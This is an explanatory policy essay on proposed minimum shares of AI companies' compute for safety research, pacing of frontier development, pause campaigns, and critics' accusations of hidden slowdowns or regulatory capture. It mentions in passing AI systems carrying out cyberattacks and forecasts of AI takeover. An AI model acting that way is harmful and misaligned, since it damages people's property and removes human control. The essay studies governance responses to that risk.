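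That argument also counts against the one-third proposal. If researchers could learn so little from the models of 2023, a third of that year's research budgets would have bought much less than Bengio and colleagues hoped. They would presumably reply that early preparation is cheap compared with late preparation. Gan's model supports them, but it assumes that researchers can learn about safety from early AI models. The disagreement matters for the design of a floor, because on Amodei's view the share should rise as models improve, while Gan's best customer-funded schedule starts high and falls.

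Amodei wrote that pacing means giving companies adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. He did not propose a halt. His plan had three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with governments' help, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. None of the steps sets a minimum share for safety research, but evaluators inside a company could check whether it kept to one.

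Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other companies' leaders responded the same day. Within an hour Elon Musk, whose company had not joined the July letter, posted "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. In an interview released that day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

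Altman's most concrete promise was to bring in evaluators, as Anthropic had. According to ABC News, he also said that OpenAI could act on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Critics called for proof, and by the end of the month rahulxyz (2026) complained in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that the companies had kept releasing stronger models. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks pacing is popular partly because nobody has settled what it means. Leicht takes it to mean choosing the speed of development, faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't.

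In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei again rejected a pause. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. He also went further than before in the measures he proposed, calling for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

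Anthropic also started some of this on its own. Besides the 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve the next one, it delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Lifland estimates that such a hold would set progress back by a few days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have been rewarding prudence, or they may have noticed that the measures would cost little.

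Amodei now wants slower capability gains and says so in the titles of his essays, so his position is not a hidden pause. A suspicious reader could still wonder whether "investment" was always a euphemism for "slowing". He says events in 2026 changed his mind, and his dismissal of the 2023 pause fits that account. His second essay fits it a little less well, because he writes there that Anthropic's founding plan already included building AI "at the pace needed to get it right".

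### Slowing down to go faster

Some people support pacing because they want AI sooner. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026), published the day after Amodei's first essay, makes this argument under the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The line adapts a military saying, which means that hurrying causes mistakes that take longer to fix than moving carefully would have taken. In AI, hurrying could cause an accident or a public backlash that stopped development altogether. Berkowitz saw a similar motive in September's endorsements. With Senator Bernie Sanders pushing for a forced pause, publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

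The same reasoning applies to a floor, and the delays worked out earlier give a rough test. A year-long halt at the start of the takeoff period would delay its end by 6.1 months. A 25 percent floor that takes its compute from capability research would delay it by 2.6 months, so it brings AI sooner on average only if it lowers the chance of such a halt by at least 43 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from research spending, because a halt would have to be quite likely in the first place and safety research would have to prevent it. A 10 percent floor causes a delay of about half a month and needs a reduction of only 8 points, which is easier to believe. A floor met with customers' compute may cause no delay, in which case any reduction is enough.

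## Do pause advocates want floors as a route to a pause?

Rao supports pacing because it could bring AI sooner, whereas pause advocates want AI to arrive later. A few of them say publicly that they see a floor as a step towards a longer slowdown. Others ask for a halt directly, or think more safety research would do harm.

The best evidence comes from AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals, which aimed mainly to reduce existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control from it. The group listed four measures, starting with the easiest to set up. The first was a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The second was the minimum shares for customers and safety research. The third, which could replace those minimums, was a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. The fourth was a legal limit on the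 risk a company may create, as estimated by outside assessors.

In that list the floor comes after the pause. The group described the pause as a stopgap until the government had rules under which training could resume, and a floor was one of those rules. So in the main plan, a floor would help end a pause.

The group wants the trial floor of 5 to 20 percent now, before any pause. It expects this trial to bring more direct benefit than the others it suggests, and it wants practice with the rules on what companies must publish. If a company has to publish everything, it will keep its best methods out of its safety experiments for fear of leaks, and the research will be less relevant to its real models. But a company allowed to withhold too much can do capability research and call it safety research. The group would adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without much capability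 progress, and only then raise the floor to about 25 percent.

The same document gives reasons to slow AI early. Early pacing "sets a precedent that makes it easier to pace later" and teaches officials and auditors how to do it. A government that waits for a danger point may never act, either because it changes its mind or because people don't agree that AI has reached that point until well after it has. Any company that joined the trial would therefore know that the trial's designers hoped to ask for more.

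The group's public position then hardened. In August, some members thought slowing AI sharply right away was clearly good and others thought it neutral or only weakly good, though all supported a moderate trial. On 10 November Lifland wrote that companies should begin pacing "as soon as possible". Later that month Dean and Larsen estimated that holding capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the burst of progress they expect once AI improves itself) by a year. They thought a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and wrote that governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as their group's own plan for an international slowdown or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement to keep anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely.

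On 1 December Lifland went further, saying the best course was "to pause AI R&D as soon as possible". The United States would use the pause to show China it was serious and to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland expects making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

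AI Futures Project therefore wants delay. It would probably still support a floor that delayed nothing because all the chips came from those used to serve customers, since it expects the safety research to be useful. But it would consider such a floor far too little.

A floor could also create tools that a pause would need. Under Dean and Larsen's disclosure plan, a company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours. Software and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and an independent auditor checks the result. These records can show whether a company spends 25 percent of its compute on safety, and also whether it spends any on capability work. Dean and Larsen say openly that if lawmakers later require pacing, a tested system of this kind will make the law quicker to write.

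The transparent floor that AI Futures Project prefers would be less useful for a later pause. Its auditors would mostly check that the company had published its safety work, so they would learn little about the rest of its compute, which is the part that matters in a pause. The group also sees a problem with having a safety floor during a pause, because a company could continue its capability research and call it safety. It would like to include a floor if someone can solve that problem. For anyone who wants a complete halt, though, a safety floor could let some capability research continue.

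### A quarter of all compute by 205 points

The most explicit link between a floor and a later pause is in a post of 19 November 2026 by ptd on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. ptd asks companies to commit to spending 25 percent of their compute on safety by the time AI reaches 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more as capabilities rise further. If companies don't commit to this, ptd asks people to push governments to pressure them.

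ptd describes this as a middle-ground demand and says that it is "obviously, not enough". AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything at about 210 points, so the full 25 percent would be due only just before the end of the takeoff period. The attraction is that companies might agree to it, and that it could set precedents that prepare for "a more sophisticated pause".

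The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where ptd says safety often makes up 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs, even at the low end of the estimates. The 205 points come from comparing Chernobyl, which ptd says caused $700 billion in damage, with the 2026 hack of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The hack is arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion, and the strongest public model at the time scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points, because five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks that AI could complete.

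Chernobyl is 6.9 to 7.9 doublings above the Binance hack. At five points per doubling, that adds 34 to 39 points, so a Chernobyl-sized AI disaster would score 203 to 208.

The answer depends almost entirely on the doubling rule, which ptd admits is "heavily simplified and inaccurate". If danger doubled every ten points instead, the same calculation would give a score of about 240, which AI would reach long after overtaking the experts. The nuclear comparison is a better argument for spending heavily on safety than for devoting 25 percent of compute to research. A power company that pays for safety systems is protecting a particular plant against accidents that engineers largely understand. An AI company's nearest equivalent is the monitoring and security around its running models. A research floor might not count that work, and the research it does count may or may not find better protections.

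A floor that took full effect at 205 points would also do little to slow AI progress, because the delay from moving compute builds up gradually and would have only five points in which to do so. A pause advocate would have to value the floor for the precedent or the research instead.

ptd wants a pause eventually and says so in the post that proposes the floor. Critics can fairly quote it as an example of someone who sees a floor as preparation for a pause. It is weak evidence of a wider strategy, since the post had a score of 4 and a single comment.

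### Asking for the halt itself

Better-known campaigners have mostly called for a pause openly. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Common Dreams published *‘Hit the Brakes’* (Conley, 2026), which quoted Senator Bernie Sanders demanding "a PAUSE on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence".

Two months later, on 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Their case rests on California's law against unfair business practices, which they say the companies break by putting people's health at risk and hindering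 them from using what they own, including computers. The nonprofits also say the threat has forced them to divert resources from other work. They cite as evidence cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' warnings that AI could destroy humanity. The plaintiffs state their aim in the headline of their announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

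The campaign group PauseAI (2024) is just as direct in its October 2024 proposal, which would stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers could guarantee their safety and keep them under democratic control. A treaty would set up an international agency to approve large training runs. If the safety problem proved unsolvable, the pause would be permanent.

PauseAI's proposal also lists two measures under the heading "Other measures that effectively slow down". The first is a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, which PauseAI recommends because it would help with copyright, slow the growth of inequality and slow progress towards superintelligence. The second would make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models. The copyright ban supports part of the critics' suspicion, because a pause group is backing it partly for the delay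 it would cause, though it also has a respectable purpose. But PauseAI says openly in the heading that these measures slow AI down, and the list doesn't include a minimum share for safety research.

The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, explain how to count all the computation behind an AI model's output, from training the model to running it. Controls on that total limit how much computing goes into a model, whereas a floor governs how a company divides its compute. A company could therefore obey Aguirre's kind of limit while doing no safety research.

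Advocates who believe the public supports a pause also have less reason to disguise one. PauseAI cites polls in which 64 to 69 percent of Americans supported a pause. A disguise could still help with legislators and companies, who may be harder to persuade, but the open campaigns for a pause make it less likely that the movement as a whole depends on disguise.

### Too weak, or worse than nothing

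Some pause advocates have reasons to oppose a floor. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, opposes even a ban on new data centers in the United States, a much blunter way to slow AI. Two of its members, Leahy and Alfour, argued against such a ban in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* (2026), saying that policies which do not directly target superintelligence "will predictably fail". They expected companies to move abroad or invest in better algorithms. By their figures, training a model equal to OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73. They also argued that a ban in one country would weaken that country against rivals that had made no such commitment.

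A national floor has some of the same faults. It targets a company's budget rather than superintelligence, and it doesn't bind China. The point about algorithms is weaker here because companies need compute to test new algorithms, and a floor that takes chips from capability research leaves fewer for those tests. Leahy and Alfour would accept controls on compute within an international agreement that took effect only once enough countries had joined, so a floor could perhaps be part of such an agreement.

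Their colleague Alex Amadori makes a more radical objection. *The Three Filters*, which Amadori wrote in a personal capacity in June 2026, claims that "all alignment work is capabilities work", where alignment means getting AI to do what people intend. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This made models better behaved, but Amadori thinks it increased their capabilities more, making them more dangerous overall. Amadori expects the same from research into how models work internally. Engineers can measure capability easily and improve it quickly, even automatically, but a person has to judge whether a change has made a model safer.

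If that is right, a floor could speed AI up. Suppose that a unit of safety compute adds *r* times as much to capability as a unit of capability research does. Moving 20 units from capability research to safety then changes the total effort going into capability by

20 × (*r* − 1)

AI Futures Project assumes that *r* is 0.2, so the company loses the equivalent of 16 units and slows down. At *r* = 1, the floor doesn't change its speed. Amadori suspects that some safety researchers advance capabilities more than most people on the capability teams do, which would put *r* above 1 for their work. The floor would then speed up AI even though it takes chips from capability research, and a duty to publish would let every competitor use the gains.

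Neither value comes from measurement. Amadori relies on a prediction and one past technique, which was unusually valuable commercially because it made chatbots pleasant to use. Testing a model for dangerous abilities seems much less likely to make it more capable. A value above 1 for all safety research is hard to believe, but a value above 0.2 is plausible for some of it.

Amadori thinks safety research can be useful once countries have agreed to stop racing and can check on each other, because the other plans for building AI safely then become "much more feasible". Until then, Amadori expects companies to make AI only as safe as it has to be for people to use it. The halt therefore has to come first, which reverses the order that supporters of a floor have in mind. Amadori made a similar complaint about Amodei's June essay on AI policy, arguing that the world needs to restrict the development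 of powerful AI, not only its release.

Other pause advocates worry that a floor would be just for show. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI, and news outlets reported that the company wanted a pause. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* replied that Anthropic wanted no such thing. ControlAI accused Anthropic and OpenAI of expressing concern to worried audiences and promising rapid progress to enthusiastic ones, without committing to anything. It compared them to the tobacco industry and told readers not to treat deliberately vague statements as victories. This is the opposite of the hidden pause charge, since ControlAI suspects that talk of slowing down conceals a plan to continue at full speed.

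A voluntary spending pledge could easily serve that purpose. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent was more specific than most corporate statements, and the company still appears not to have kept it. An audited floor would be harder to fake and closer to the actions and unequivocal statements that ControlAI asks people to look for. But a company could meet the floor and use the rest of its compute to build superintelligence. ControlAI wants to ban that, so the floor would not satisfy it.

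A floor might also make the race look respectable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raised a related worry about Anthropic on 2 December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei defends his "Race to the Top" but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He considers even Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the gain in safety is not worth the acceleration. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still lead others to raise their standards.

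The same could happen with a floor. Suppose a company reaches 25 percent, advertises it, and attracts researchers and investors who would otherwise have stayed away. It then has more money and talent for capability research. Whether the world is safer depends on what the safety research finds, and someone who expects little from that research will think the company has gained a good reputation at little expense.

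Mowshowitz still supports partial measures. He had already said he wanted companies to put more resources into safety, and he argued in his piece on the July letter that governments and companies must prepare for pacing before they need it. In December he agreed with Amodei that a federal AI law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. A spending floor would meet part of the window-dressing objection if it left stronger rules possible, but it would confirm the objection if Congress passed it in exchange for blocking state laws.

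### Are they hiding it?

AI Futures Project and ptd have both written publicly that they want AI to slow down, so neither is hiding a pause. Lifland has already called in public for a halt to AI research and development, so it is hard to think of a further aim he could be hiding. The August document listed a pause as its first option and reported that some members already wanted a sharp slowdown. A company that read it before agreeing to a trial floor would therefore have had fair warning, even if, as a critic might say, the document was a softer way to sell the same goal.

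People have accused pause advocates of dishonesty on other matters. One critic called ControlAI's leaders "quite consistently deceptive" about their concern with existential risk. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, replied that they had talked about that risk for years, and pointed to his 2023 *TIME* article calling for international coordination to prevent it. The dispute is about how ControlAI presents its reasons for worrying about AI, not about spending floors, which ControlAI does not campaign for.

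AI Futures Project has published its plan to raise a 5 percent floor to 25 percent, but the plan is in a long technical post, and a legislator could vote for the 5 percent floor without having heard of the organization. That doesn't make AI Futures Project secretive, but it is a reason for legislators to ask where a proposal came from.

A later sponsor who borrows the group's text may not share its wish for a pause. Suppose a state senator copies the 5 percent trial into a bill and describes it only as a way to make AI products safer. That may be all she wants. Her opponents can reasonably ask whether she intends to raise the floor later and whether she hopes it will lead to a pause. If she does hope so and denies it, she is concealing her aim, however open AI Futures Project has been about its own.

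## Who calls safety rules a hidden slowdown, and on what grounds?

A senator who sponsored the 5 percent trial would face experienced opponents, but so far they have fought other proposals. Investors, White House advisers, chipmakers and conservative editors do not mention a minimum share for safety research in their best-known attacks on AI safety rules. They attack licensing, limits on who may use the newest models, requests to relax antitrust law, and open calls to slow down. Calling a spending minimum a hidden pause extends these attacks to a new target, and some apply to it better than others.

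### What the critics were attacking

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the charge its usual form in June 2023, in an essay on how AI would save the world. He wrote that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology", and dismissed killer robots as fiction. He compared the push for regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought drink was wicked and bootleggers supported because they made money selling it illegally. In his account, AI's Baptists sincerely believe that it could destroy humanity, while its bootleggers are company bosses who would earn more if rules kept out start-ups and open models, which anyone can download and run. Andreessen suspected that some of the Baptists were bootleggers too, because universities and activist groups paid them to raise the alarm. His essay appeared four months before Bengio and colleagues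 proposed their one-third minimum, so it was not a response to that proposal.

A year later Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Their venture firm, which invests in AI start-ups, later helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025. The committee's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act. That law makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but sets no minimum for safety research. The committee's leaders said such state laws would slow American progress and help China.

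David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In January he warned that the country could "lose the AI race" through too much "pessimism" (Bove, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, 2026). In June he objected to government limits on access to the most advanced models (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). In August he said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation (*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, 2026).

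Sacks made his sharpest attack on the weekend of Amodei's September essay, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected any system of official approval that would override product liability, the law that makes sellers pay for harm their products do. *Hey Dario* (2026), a conservative editorial in the Washington Free Beacon, quotes him at greater length. In that extract, he tells the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", since customers already want reliable models.

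This is almost the opposite of the hidden pause charge. Amodei had asked for a slowdown in the title of his essay. Sacks told him to go ahead, and accused him of hiding self-interest. Sacks does not seem to think the danger is imaginary, although he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were "becoming a panic". *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a hostile review of the podcast he co-hosts, says the hosts repeatedly agreed that AI poses an existential risk.

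Sacks also said that he would accept narrow rules on transparency and audits if the auditors were truly independent, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng in September 2026. He might therefore accept an audited report of how companies divide their compute, but he would not accept a compulsory minimum for safety research, because he thinks liability and customers already give companies enough reason to make their products safe. That argument is weakest for the largest dangers. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion in court, so liability gives it no reason to worry about the other $9 trillion of a $10 trillion disaster.

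Other critics attacked Amodei's politics. The Free Beacon's editors, who agreed with Sacks, added that pacing AI globally would give up America's lead over China. The conservative journalist Mollie Hemingway said that the people behind the alarm wanted "control for a post-Trump environment", so that they could censor and "keep anybody else out for decades to come" (LaChance, *Mollie Hemingway*, 2026). President Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage, and described the push for a slowdown as politically motivated. Huang played down the risks of AI. Nvidia would lose sales if companies stopped building, but a spending floor mostly changes what companies do with their chips, so a chipmaker has less reason to oppose it. Hemingway's charge applies even less to a floor, since a rule about research budgets gives nobody control over what a model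 may say.

### Two accusations, two remedies

Andreessen's "Baptists" are true believers who want every AI company to slow down, especially the leaders, because they are closest to building something dangerous, while his "bootleggers" are companies that seek regulatory capture through rules that slow their rivals more than themselves. Pause advocates and AI companies can be bitterly opposed. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that something has gone wrong if the companies get any vote on what happens next.

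The two kinds of critic also want different remedies. Critics who fear that believers will use a floor to stop AI will want to cap it, give it an expiry date, or have no floor at all. Those who fear capture will want to limit the companies' part in writing and enforcing the rules, and may want tougher rules than the companies propose. A promise never to raise the floor above 5 percent would reassure the first group, but the second might suspect that the companies had wanted 5 percent all along.

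Regulatory capture also depends on details that matter little to someone who sincerely supports the rules. A spending floor of 25 percent takes the same proportion from a large company as from a small one, but the cost of an audit may not. If an audit costs $5 million, a developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute pays an extra 0.05 percent, while one that spends $50 million pays an extra 10 percent. A floor that required both to be audited would therefore favour the larger company. Most proposals avoid this by covering only frontier developers.

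Hemingway combines the two accusations by describing a political faction that wants both to gain control and to keep competitors out. R Street, a free-market think tank, separates them. It describes safety advocates as a diverse community whose worries range from lost jobs to extinction, and treats regulatory capture as a further danger that arises when industry shapes the resulting rules to its own advantage.

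### The case that believers want to stop AI

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, comes close to confirming part of the accusation. She writes that the stakes of over-regulating AI are "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it. She adds that getting the rules wrong will very often mean unintended slowing, whose stakes she considers similarly small. A legislator with these views would have little reason to check whether a spending minimum took chips from customers or from capability research, because they would see little harm in an accidental delay.

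Grace published this openly, under her own name on a public forum. She complained that people around her worry too much about over-regulation. If she describes them correctly, many people who fear AI are more wary of slowing it down by accident than their critics think.

A second ground for suspicion is that the same people and money turn up in AI companies, safety groups and pause groups. Sacks questioned the independence of METR, the nonprofit that Amodei suggested as an evaluator. In 2017 OpenAI's safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano. Christiano left in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, and METR began as part of it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded AI Futures Project, which now wants a pause. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, is also a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

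These ties show that many of the people involved share a fear, but not that they share a plan, since Tallinn's institute asked for a pause while the company he had funded kept building more powerful models. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that some of them gave up money to speak. He writes that Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

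Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. A suspicious reader will see another connection in the fact that Grace is the survey's lead author, but a critic would need to show that her questions or her sample skewed the answers. The 72 percent figure is more useful for judging floors because it suggests that many researchers want what a floor would pay for, though it doesn't measure how many want AI to slow down.

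The fear that regulation grows once it begins has firmer support. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* describes Amodei's reasoning that transparency laws come first and give policymakers the evidence to write more binding rules later, such as compulsory testing. AI Futures Project has a similar plan for its trial floor. Legislators can also tighten a floor unusually easily, by changing one number, and the effect rises steeply. In the earlier example, a 10 percent floor taken from capability research delayed the end of the takeoff period by half a month, and a 50 percent floor by almost ten months.

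Supporters can reply that each increase in the minimum would need another vote, unless the law let an agency set the figure. AI laws have not grown quickly so far. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. *Transformer* uses those dates to argue that Amodei's step-by-step approach is dangerously slow for someone who expects powerful AI within a year or two. A critic could answer that after a disaster, frightened legislators would move faster and simply raise the percentage already in the law. That is a good reason to debate how high the minimum could acceptably go before passing even a low one.

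The argument about China applies whatever the motives for a slowdown, because an open one would shrink America's lead as much as a disguised one. Its strength depends on how long the delay is. If the United States is six months ahead and China keeps racing, a 25 percent floor that takes its compute from capability research would cause a delay of 2.6 months by the end of the takeoff period, leaving a lead of 3.4 months. The 70/25/5 split would cause a delay of 10 to 15 months, more than the whole lead. A floor that takes compute from customers might cause no delay, unless lost revenue later meant fewer chips. The argument is therefore strong against the most demanding proposals but weak against a small trial.

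The Free Beacon's editors aimed this argument at *global* pacing, which is meant to slow China as well. They cited John Podhoretz, the editor of *Commentary* magazine, who had compared global pacing to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's demand for international control of atomic energy, which President Truman dismissed. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so the disagreement is partly about whether China would keep such a deal.

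### The case that leading companies want the rules

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in the Michigan newspaper The Alpena News, gives a classic example of capture in which U.S. airlines took control of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that regulated them. In 40 years, the board never approved a new major carrier. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the word "capture" is too kind to the AI companies. The airlines had to win over an existing regulator, whereas in Carney's view big business created the AI rules and has controlled them from the start.

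The timing of Anthropic's share offering made people more suspicious. The company filed confidentially for the offering in June 2026, around the time it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to pause AI (The Executive Brief, *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*). By the time of Amodei's September essay, the offering was close. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion and had just made a profit two quarters in a row. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to business: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Altman, by contrast, had ruled out a public offering for OpenAI in 2026.

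The dates are weak evidence of a scheme, though. A warning can make a product sound powerful, but it can also frighten investors. These investors had to decide whether to buy shares in a company whose chief executive wanted to slow its main activity. Amodei's worries are much older than the offering. Alexander found that in 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he was debating the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei was saying that AI companies needed to cooperate on safety.

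A leading company that pursued regulatory capture by lobbying for slow approvals would also lose revenue from its most valuable product. In June 2026 Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), explained that companies recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Every week that a government holds up the release shortens that period.

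But Ball's reasoning assumes that competitors keep advancing. If all the leading companies slowed down together, each model would stay near the frontier for longer and could earn more before it needed a replacement. Sacks's charge of a "cartel" therefore has some economic basis. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that an antitrust lawsuit on 21 September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI, possibly harming paying subscribers.

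If companies meet a spending floor with chips that now serve customers, the floor may not slow AI. But every company would then sell less of a service that is already scarce, and prices would probably rise, as they do under a cartel. So the version of a floor that best answers the charge of a hidden pause is also the one most open to the charge of being a cartel. The companies would still have to use the freed chips for research that earns nothing, which a real cartel would avoid.

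Foreign competition makes a spending floor a poor tool for regulatory capture. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open models erode their commercial edge. A ban on open models might help these companies, but an American spending floor would hurt them because it would not bind their Chinese competitors.

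The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that regulatory capture explains why AI executives support a pause, and his co-blogger Tyler Cowen agrees. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) offers rivalry for power as a better explanation. He says Amodei, Altman and Musk each distrust the others with very powerful AI, and each sincerely believes the world would be better off if his own company won. Cowen thinks they worry about safety but worry more about losing. He advises watching what companies spend on compute, which was still rising in September despite the talk of a pause.

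Cowen's test works well for a halt, since a company that expected to stop training would have little reason to rush to buy chips. It is less useful for a minimum on safety spending, because a company that gave a quarter of its compute to safety would still want as much compute as it could get.

Karpf's criticism stands despite most of these replies, because it would apply even if Amodei were sincere. Amodei wants the government to make every company adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which Karpf thinks would give Anthropic a competitive advantage. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company. If the money comes from people who have invested in Anthropic, the evaluators aren't independent. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's employees at the next desk earn, they will soon apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares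 the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. A minimum for safety spending would have the same weakness if auditors friendly to the companies decided what counted as safety research.

Karpf concludes that the government should regulate AI more forcefully and listen less to the industry about how. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks, from the other political side, wants fewer rules, yet he and Karpf both cite Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who wants companies held liable for the harm their products cause. The European Union begins applying strict product liability to software on 9 December 2026.

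Those who call safety rules a hidden slowdown also have interests at stake. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies capture governments and found that the most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Sacks and Andreessen use much the same arguments against safety rules. In the headline of *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Techdirt adds that Andreessen and Horowitz's support for Trump "was always about access & power". Leading the Future's early backers also included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which casts doubt on the idea that leading companies all want more regulation. A legislator who gives Amodei's arguments less weight because he owns shares in Anthropic should do the same with the arguments of investors who profit when the rules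 are light.

### "Stop it yourselves"

Critics had already raised many of these objections to the employees' letter of July 2026. They said it was naive about China and amounted to regulatory capture and virtue signalling, and they complained that an industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop by itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in all these criticisms.

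The charge of regulatory capture is the weakest of these objections, because the letter proposed no rule that could hurt a competitor. The charge of virtue signalling implies that the signatories gave up nothing by signing, which was probably true for many of them but doesn't make the request a bad one. Calling the letter naive about China assumes that the international work it asked for would fail.

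The complaint that companies could simply stop is harder to answer. According to Axios, Altman said that the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The usual reply is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma: all might prefer a slower race, but none wants to slow down alone. In the earlier example, a company that cut capability research to meet a 25 percent floor on safety research, while its rival did not, would be 2.6 months behind by the end of the takeoff period.

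In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that a single company has better options than this reply suggests. It could halt capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. A company could treat a floor the same way, by raising safety research to 25 percent of its compute for six months and keeping it there only if others matched it. By the formula used earlier, the company in the example would end the six months about one month behind, which is a small delay for finding out whether competitors mean what they say about pacing. Irving cautions, however, that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

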